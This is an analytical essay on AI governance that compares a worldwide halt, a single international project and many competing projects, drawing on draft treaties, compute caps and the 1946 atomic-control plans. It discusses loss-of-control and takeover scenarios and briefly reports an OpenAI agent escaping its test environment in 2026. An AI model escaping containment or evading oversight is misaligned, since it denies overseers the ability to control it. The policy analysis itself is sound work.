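where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a rival that is 15 days behind is ready on day 25 and survives. One that is 25 days behind is ready on day 35 and does not. The lag between the leading American and Chinese developers is months, so if attacks took only days, permitting many projects would not by itself preserve a balance of power.

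War is most likely when a single state or company controls the only project, because, as Aguirre argues, other governments might try to destroy it. The Foresight Institute's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the expectation of a takeover could be enough to provoke them. Joint ownership by the great powers removes much of the motive, although a member that feared losing control of the project might still use force. With several projects, the risk of war depends on how large a lead anyone has and how decisive that lead would be. A halt also carries a risk of war, since states may have to threaten force against a suspected violator and could be wrong about whether it is breaking the rules.

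### Should the West have only one project?

Hadshar and Davidson consider merging only the Western projects. China's would remain, so the world would go from many projects to at least two, rather than one. They think merging would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also reduce it and because companies compete on safety as well as speed.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment. But China might also centralise and work harder to steal the model weights, and a large state project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that created the project to beat China would also find it harder to justify a pause.

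Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. Designers could give a single project checks and balances, for example by requiring it to share its models with private companies that compete to sell access. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly would share access only while someone forced it to, whereas competition pushes companies to sell their services.

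Some people argue that growing training costs will lead to centralisation anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both break even. A natural monopoly is therefore not inevitable, but a government could still merge the companies for military reasons.

Their case relies heavily on regulators being able to restrain rival companies, which the race models suggest would take a lot of work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company that loses ground to its rivals by being cautious will probably not stay cautious for long without rules that bind them too.

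A more basic objection is that people who agree about the effects of merging projects could still disagree about whether to merge, because they start from different estimates of the risk of doom from misaligned AI. Hadshar and Davidson put this risk below 10%. Suppose that merging cuts it by a fifth but adds five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that dictatorship and doom are equally bad. For someone who starts from a 10% risk of doom, merging removes two points of risk and adds five, so it is a mistake. For someone who starts from 50%, it removes ten and adds five, so it is worthwhile.

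Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong, including that it may be possible to secure only a single project. They also note that a good single project and good regulation of several both depend on a competent US government, so neither choice protects against an incompetent one. They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

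An international monopoly that included China would address the worry about provoking China into a race. But it would heighten the worry about concentrated power, because no comparable project would exist anywhere to expose abuses or offer an alternative.

### One superintelligence or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favor having many superintelligences over having one, even if AI systems escape human control. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one exists, humanity has a 10% chance of having an ally. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be allies, and humans might survive as a junior partner in a coalition, as small countries do among large ones.

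Adding projects raises the chance of an accident, but it also raises the chance that at least one system is friendly. With twenty systems, that chance is 88%, while the chance that all of them are friendly is practically nil. Which figure matters depends on whether one hostile system is enough to destroy everyone or one friendly system is enough to protect them. If attack is easier than defence, as many people fear for engineered viruses, one hostile system is more likely to be enough. The argument also assumes that each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed method, all twenty systems would be hostile, and having many would not help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humans could also die as bystanders in a long conflict among the AIs, and call their preference for many systems tentative.

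The writer Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) contrasts one supposedly perfect AI, built by trustworthy people who got there first, with a "messy" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful systems. Naam favors the second on political grounds, arguing that plural societies have been more resilient and freer, and that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from concentrated power. Naam also argues that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want a single project.

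The historical argument deserves weight, particularly against plans to seize a lead and rule benevolently. It is weaker as a general guide, because societies survived the accidents of printing presses and mobile phones and could learn from them. One of Naam's readers, Rod Deyo, pointed out that nobody would welcome a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since Naam wrote in July, an OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment has made loss of control slightly less hypothetical, although it was far from a takeover. Naam also compares only two futures, leaving out a halt and a small number of regulated projects.

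### Four scenarios from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), rates four scenarios by how much of each risk they carry. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. The second column matches the scenarios to the number of projects.

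| Scenario | Projects | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Zero | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project: the US government races for control of AI worldwide | One, if it succeeds | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies develop AI with little government intervention | Many | High | High | Mid | Mid |
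| Threat of Sabotage: states hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival projects | Several | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher rate the halt best or joint best on every risk. These ratings are their own judgements and seem to describe a halt that works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but do not obviously count the chance that a halt fails towards its risks. They treat the alternatives less generously. Their one-project scenario is a national bid for dominance rather than a jointly governed laboratory, and their many-project scenario has hardly any rules. The table makes a fair case against racing and against leaving companies alone, but it does not show that a halt is better than a well-run international monopoly or a strict licensing system.

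Barnett and Scher sensibly suggest that states could build the monitoring and legal powers for a halt in advance and decide later whether to use them. This responds to people who doubt that a halt is necessary now, and the same powers would also help to police one project or several.

### Altman's three endgames

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a meeting about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The article cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, not a published OpenAI plan.

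*Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) describes three possible outcomes. In one, several companies would continue under common safety standards, with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The "Demis plan", which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, would merge the main laboratories or channel their work through one body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That body would supply models to the participating countries. Under the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first developer whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this plan "terrible".

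Altman's three paths amount to many projects under inspection, one shared project and one unaccountable project; none is a halt. According to a Chinese summary, Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), Altman leaned towards the agency, an idea he had already backed publicly in 2023, and said that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote. He also said that the agency and the merger would both need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime, which is the trap described in the race models.

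On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote publicly that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that a laboratory should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

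## Zero projects: how a worldwide halt would work

A worldwide halt has to settle the questions that Altman and Brockman left open, with answers that bind every state, including those leading in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A halt requires the largest sacrifice from the leading states, which have the most to lose, while licensing and non-proliferation can let them keep their position.

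Their paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the full text of a fifteen-article agreement. The agreement would stay in force until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They describe its figures as best guesses. Because they accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign, they sketch a path in stages, beginning with a joint US–Chinese declaration and confidential exchanges about data centres.

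### Limits on training

The parties promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the practical limits apply to computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on a chip.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free to proceed |
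| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, the developer has to open its code and data to inspectors. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. A Brazilian company training a mid-sized language model would need the consent of both governments.

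The cap is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. People could keep using all of these models, but the limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, inspectors have to control what people run as well as what they train, which is much more intrusive.

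### How a fixed cap erodes

A cap on computation limits capability less over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls by two-thirds each year, or by half about every seven and a half months.

Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the day the agreement takes effect, a hundred times the cap. (The starting figure is invented.) After t years it takes 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP. The last column below shows how long training would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

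| Years after the start | FLOP needed | Status under the original limits | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Prohibited | 200 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | 22 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited, just | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | Legal with approval | 10 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | Legal with approval | 11 days |
| 9 | 5.1 × 10²¹ | Legal without approval | 4 days |

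After 4.2 years, a developer could reach the capability while staying under the cap and breaking no rules, and after 8.4 years it could do so without asking for permission.

The parties could lower the cap every year, but this would soon become oppressive. To keep pace, the cap would have to fall to 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years, so the parties would be banning training that at first needed no approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would fall from 16 to one in two and a half years, and soon afterwards it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

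Progress also comes in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a cap obsolete before its next review.

### Limits on research, and room for narrow AI

The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, the design of faster AI chips and advances in making them. Officials would classify this work as either controlled, in which case they would monitor it, or prohibited, in which case nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Each state would have to punish violations at home.

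The ban would need to work well, though not perfectly. In the example above, if the computation needed for the capability is to stay above an unchanged cap for 30 years, it can halve at most once every four and a half years. Research would have to slow to about a seventh of its historical pace.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

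Nuclear secrets were also easier to contain. A bomb needs rare materials, whereas Scher and colleagues concede that a new training method may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They also concede that a different approach to AI using far less computation would defeat the agreement. A long halt therefore depends most on the research clause, which is also the hardest to enforce.

A halt also has to allow narrow AI, or few countries would tolerate it for long. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. Officials can exempt a medical model or a self-driving system from the 10²⁴ cap. But a more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and developers could disguise a forbidden project as an exempt one. Officials would have to decide case by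 case what to allow. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers.

### Registering the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Officials would track new chips from the factory and count broken ones as working until somebody certified their destruction.

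A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so its owner could not easily break the cap. A lower chip limit would be harder to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even for clusters of 16, because under a timetable in the paper's appendix, authorities would register clusters of that size only in the second year.

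The bigger weakness is that the chips continue to exist. On the paper's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve days. Developing a dangerous system might take many such runs, but if a state expelled its inspectors, the others would still have little time to act. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give them a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the use of existing AI. Their choice makes the halt easier to accept, but also makes it depend heavily on states being ready to respond within days.

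### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body headed by a director-general would manage the details under the Council, and any Council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

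Other states could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and any change the United States and China agreed on would bind all parties. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the actual distribution of power and keeps the agreement flexible. Their proposal allows more Council members, and India or France would probably insist on a seat before giving up the right to train their own models.

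The Council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The Council can therefore discipline every country except the two most able to build superintelligence. To keep each other in compliance, those two would have to rely on their own intelligence services and on the right to act alone, which the draft gives every party.

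### States that refuse

A state outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though it could still rent monitored computing power from members. If it began dangerous work, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to explain itself publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Similar rules would apply to a state that withdraws.

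Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They prefer to put the threat in writing, because a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder.

The legal basis for a strike is weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and training a model is not obviously one. A state that never signed has not agreed to tolerate a strike either. The threat would probably work against a small country. But if Russia stayed out, members would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power because they suspected it of training a banned model.

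### An older cap and a conditional treaty

Two other drafts would require less of governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the same cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. This treaty is stricter in one respect, because it bans the possession and use of models above the cap as well as their development. States would therefore have to switch off DeepSeek-V3 and everything larger.

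Otherwise it is much looser. States would declare their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about an agency to check them. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where five countries, including the United States and China, have a veto. It would not limit research. To deal with erosion, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds, which raises the problem of ever more intrusive caps.

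The third draft, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), is a conditional treaty, though its audits would apply from the start. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, security and management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the models. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to stop its development.

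| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned from the start | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training, owning or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing, if the developer passes its audits |
| Existing large models | Stay in use | Must go | Stay in use |
| Research | Restricted | Free | Free |
| Who decides | The United States and China | All parties, later an agency | A network of national safety institutes |
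| States that refuse | No chips; force as a last resort | No specific measures | Trade and shared benefits as reasons to join |

The conditional treaty should be the easiest to sign, because governments would only have to agree to stop if their own experts concluded that AI is too dangerous to develop. But it relies on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves call immature. They quote the UK's institute saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

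Their wording also leaves unclear what happens when test results are inconclusive, which is the most likely case. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which would stop such a model, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which would let it continue. Since the most revealing tests may require a security clearance, an American institute might also be the only one able to stop an American company, and it would have to do so while a Chinese rival that had passed its own audit carried on. Even after a pause, this is closer to a system with many licensed projects than to a halt.

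### Have great powers ever given up anything like this?

The main objection to a halt is that it lacks precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that major powers have never clearly given up a powerful military technology without a substitute. Smaller states have done so, for instance by renouncing nuclear weapons, but they could rely on a great power to protect them, which the United States and China cannot do.

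The Biological Weapons Convention, in which the major powers agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, seems a weak counterexample. A disease can spread to the side that releases it, and the powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. British analysts thought at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. The signatories left out verification because they did not believe it was possible, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention.

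The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from placing nuclear weapons in space. Violations would be easy to see, and the treaty restricts only deployment, which rivals can respond to faster than they can to secret development. The superpowers had also largely lost interest in such weapons by the time they signed. Now that weapons in space are becoming practical, the treaty has done little to restrain the major powers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly lasted only until missile defences began to look workable.

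In all three cases the powers gave up something they did not much want, so the objection still holds. Advocates of a halt can point to larger sacrifices. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. START, the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than 4,000 warheads each under detailed inspection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. These treaties show that rivals will destroy valuable weapons and let inspectors watch. But under START each side kept thousands of warheads, whereas under a halt nobody would have even a small superintelligence.

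A better reply is that superintelligence, unlike an ordinary weapon, would not serve its owner. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the Royal United Services Institute, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If so, a ban would not deprive governments of anything they want. The history of biological weapons gives this some support, since they were unpopular partly because they endangered the side using them.

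The reply works only on governments that believe they would lose control of advanced AI. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control will see it as the most valuable weapon ever made. The cap also covers much more than uncontrollable AI. It would stop armed forces from training better systems for hacking or intelligence analysis, even ones they could control, and the objection still applies to those systems. Each power would have some reassurance, because it could keep its existing models and its rivals could not train better ones.

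Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that a cap keeps competitors close together. Many developers could end up waiting just below the cap, each tempted to cross it first, whereas without a cap one developer might pull so far ahead that the rest gave up.

### The calls for a ban in 2026

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has taken the argument to a wider public. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the magazine Persuasion in June, made much the same case as Browne, that no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in Time in September, urged governments to act before another "warning shot".

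The Future of Life Institute has asked for a narrower halt. After that month's UN General Assembly, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and shut out those that fail basic safety requirements. It called for a halt only to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Licensed companies could continue other work.

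This demand points to a gap in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It leaves people largely free to run existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. If models trained since then can, a cap on training is not enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them. It would be difficult to distinguish ordinary programming help from self-improvement.

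The most important opponent is the American president, Donald Trump. At the same General Assembly, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both Scher and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues consider American participation essential, so neither group's proposed agreement can start while this rejection remains US policy.

Other critics deny that there is anything to ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a direct answer to Miotti, argues that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist" and traces the fear of runaway AI to science fiction. But states have banned weapons in advance, including lasers designed to blind people, and a compute cap restricts training runs that already exist. The objection is stronger as a complaint that a cap takes away real benefits to prevent a disaster the critics consider imaginary.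 That dispute depends on how likely the disaster is. A reader also commented in Persuasion that nobody outside a building can tell what algorithm the scientists inside are working on, which fairly summarizes the problem with the research clause.

The AI Futures Project shares Miotti's fear but proposes a different remedy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it, and proposes delaying it until 2040. People who favour a slowdown often argue that a ban on AI research would hold back safety research, which more capable models would help with. Scher and colleagues reply that models capable enough to solve the safety problem may already be dangerous.

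Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They still want an agreement that can last for decades, because leaders could end it early if the research went well. But Gan's model suggests that a pause becomes harder to sustain as the stock of chips grows. Scher and colleagues would let the Council limit chip production, and the Council would probably have to do so if the halt lasted decades.

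## One project: how a monopoly is set up and rivals are kept out

An international monopoly is a halt that exempts one jointly governed project. It therefore needs most of a halt's limits on training and chips, plus a way to take the work away from the companies now doing it. But governments that want advanced AI can still get it from a project they partly own.

American officials proposed the same arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think their reasoning deserves another look.

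### Why the planners of 1946 gave up on inspection

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a system in which nations promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked would fail. Historians usually call their plan the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above them, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

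Their main reason was political. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so a country with its own plants is always fairly close to a weapon. Its rivals know this and will suspect it of cheating, which gives them a reason to start secret programmes of their own. The consultants thought that no team of inspectors, however skilled, could cope with that pressure.

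Inspection also looked hard to carry out. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want the job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were watching, so they would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

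So the consultants proposed moving the dangerous work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Nations could operate small research reactors and, later, power stations under licence. Inspection would become much easier, because any uranium mine the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

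This part of the argument applies well to AI. If only one project may do large training runs, inspectors who find a large run elsewhere do not have to determine its purpose. But the consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron instead of uranium. Advanced chips are scarce today, like uranium, but better training methods make them less essential.

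The consultants also made a technical mistake. They planned to lease nations "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not possible. An AI monopoly that sent member states copies of a model with the dangerous abilities trained out would similarly be hoping that nobody could put the copies to dangerous use.

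### The Baruch Plan and its collapse

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented an altered version to the UN on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for violators and said no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

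Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless anyway, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

The order of the steps was a bigger problem. The Authority would begin by surveying Soviet uranium, before the United States had given up much. The Americans could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

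Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy all of them within three months, and punish violations under their own laws. On 31 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

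Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials saw no urgent need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. He thought it would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use what it had, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

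Nobody tried international ownership, so the plan's collapse is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. It does show how hard it is to start a monopoly when one power already has the technology and another has decided to get it.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban for everyone else

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the purest AI monopoly, a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in two of the halt treaties and about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

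Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, since those companies already track the size of the jobs they host. That may be true for a start-up that rents its computers, but Google owns its data centres, so it would be policing itself. In the longer term, members would also keep a register of AI chips and cut off exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules.

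Researchers in the laboratory would begin with models about as capable as the best that existed when the ban took effect. They would look for designs that people can understand and keep within known limits, and would build something more capable only after proving the previous system safe. If they could not prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. MAGIC might therefore go years without building a more capable system, and produce mostly narrow tools for science and medicine during that time.

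The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They concede that one closed institution might make slower progress on safety than many open ones. They would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

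They also concede that a monopoly carries a danger that a halt largely avoids. The laboratory might discover how to get the same performance from a much smaller model. If the method leaked, outsiders could apply it to their largest models and make those far more powerful. A strict halt would make such research illegal, whereas a monopoly would gather the world's best researchers to do it.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

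### Belfield's allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts instead with the countries that already control the supply of advanced chips. The package has four parts:

- Each country regulates large training runs on its own territory.
- An International AI Agency checks that national rules meet a common standard.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without approved rules cannot import the most advanced chips.
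- The US government, its allies and the leading Western companies train frontier models together.

The joint project would begin with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster (probably in the United States), train one model, and then decide whether to pay for a bigger one. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. The US government would probably make the decisions, while allies would have the right to be consulted and to leave.

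Belfield prefers to compare such a project to the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies and private contractors, rather than call it a "CERN for AI", as people often do. CERN can include rival states because its physics has few military uses, whereas frontier AI has many. Belfield thinks that including China in an AI project would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage.

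Belfield compares the allied project with a private company's project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five (legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse), second on security and last on feasibility. But Belfield doesn't rank a project that includes China, so the comparison cannot show that leaving China out is better.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal (1946) | MAGIC | Belfield's project |
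|---|---|---|---|
| What it alone may do | Mine uranium, make bomb material, study explosives | Train models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing by law, but it might become the only buyer of the newest chips |
| Members | The UN's member states, including the Soviet Union | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the United States and China | The United States and democratic allies |
| How existing developers enter | The United States hands over its plants and bombs in stages | National bans, with the details left open | Companies join to get chips |

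A project is global if no state outside it could soon build a rival. MAGIC would be global if the United States and China both joined. It would then need to enforce its rules mostly against companies and smaller countries. Without China, Belfield's project would be the only one at the frontier in the Western alliance, but it would be the world's sole frontier project only while the chip restrictions worked.

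A coalition is much easier to form, because its members already share military secrets. But it leaves out the state that is best able to get around the restrictions and has the most reason to try. MAGIC could also have this problem at first, because its designers expect it to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries.

### Control the chips or stay far ahead

A monopoly can keep rivals out by controlling something they all need, as the Authority would have controlled uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it could instead build a lead so large that nobody else thinks it's worth trying to catch up. They think the United States and the European Union might manage this if they pooled their resources. Belfield's project would use both methods.

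Cheaper training undermines control of chips the same way it undermines a halt. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold, which would become as intrusive as it would under a halt. Belfield accepts that the case for the whole package would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge clusters unnecessary.

A lead holds up better when training comes to need less computation, but it may not protect anyone. Suppose the project uses ten times as much computation as its nearest rival, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year for both. The ratio between them stays at ten, but after t years the rival can do what once took 3ᵗ times as much computation. It therefore matches the project's present model when 3ᵗ = 10, after about 2.1 years, without buying any more chips. The project will have a better model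 by then, but if its present model could help design a pathogen, the rival's can too. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in this case a lead is not enough and the world would also need some form of verification.

If someone steals the model weights, chip controls still limit how many copies the thief can run and make it harder to train a successor. Theft does more damage to a monopoly that depends on its lead, because the lead disappears at once and returns only when the project finishes a better model. Belfield expects a decision about a new generation every one to two years, so a thief who takes the weights just after a training run could match the project's best model for about that long.

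Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level should usually stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth. A government-run project could reach those levels with windowless offices, intrusive vetting and a ban on personal phones, but Belfield expects this to slow research and drive away staff, which would reduce the project's lead. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from the public, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the secret to the Soviet Union.

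Neither method looks reliable against a great power. When Belfield wrote, China had spent decades trying to build its own chip supply chain without success. American export controls were already in force then, yet the best Chinese developers are still only months behind. A monopoly could tighten the controls, but a large country may still find a substitute, and Groves's confidence about Soviet uranium proved misplaced.

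Rival companies are more likely to give up than rival governments, because companies stop spending when they expect to lose money. A government that believes its survival is at stake may pay almost anything. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet atomic bomb programme cost more than the American one, even though the Soviet Union was much poorer and had just been through a devastating war.

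### Merging, buying or closing the companies

The planners of 1946 had only one finished bomb programme to absorb, and the US government controlled it. An AI monopoly would have to take over the work of several private companies whose shareholders expect to profit from that work.

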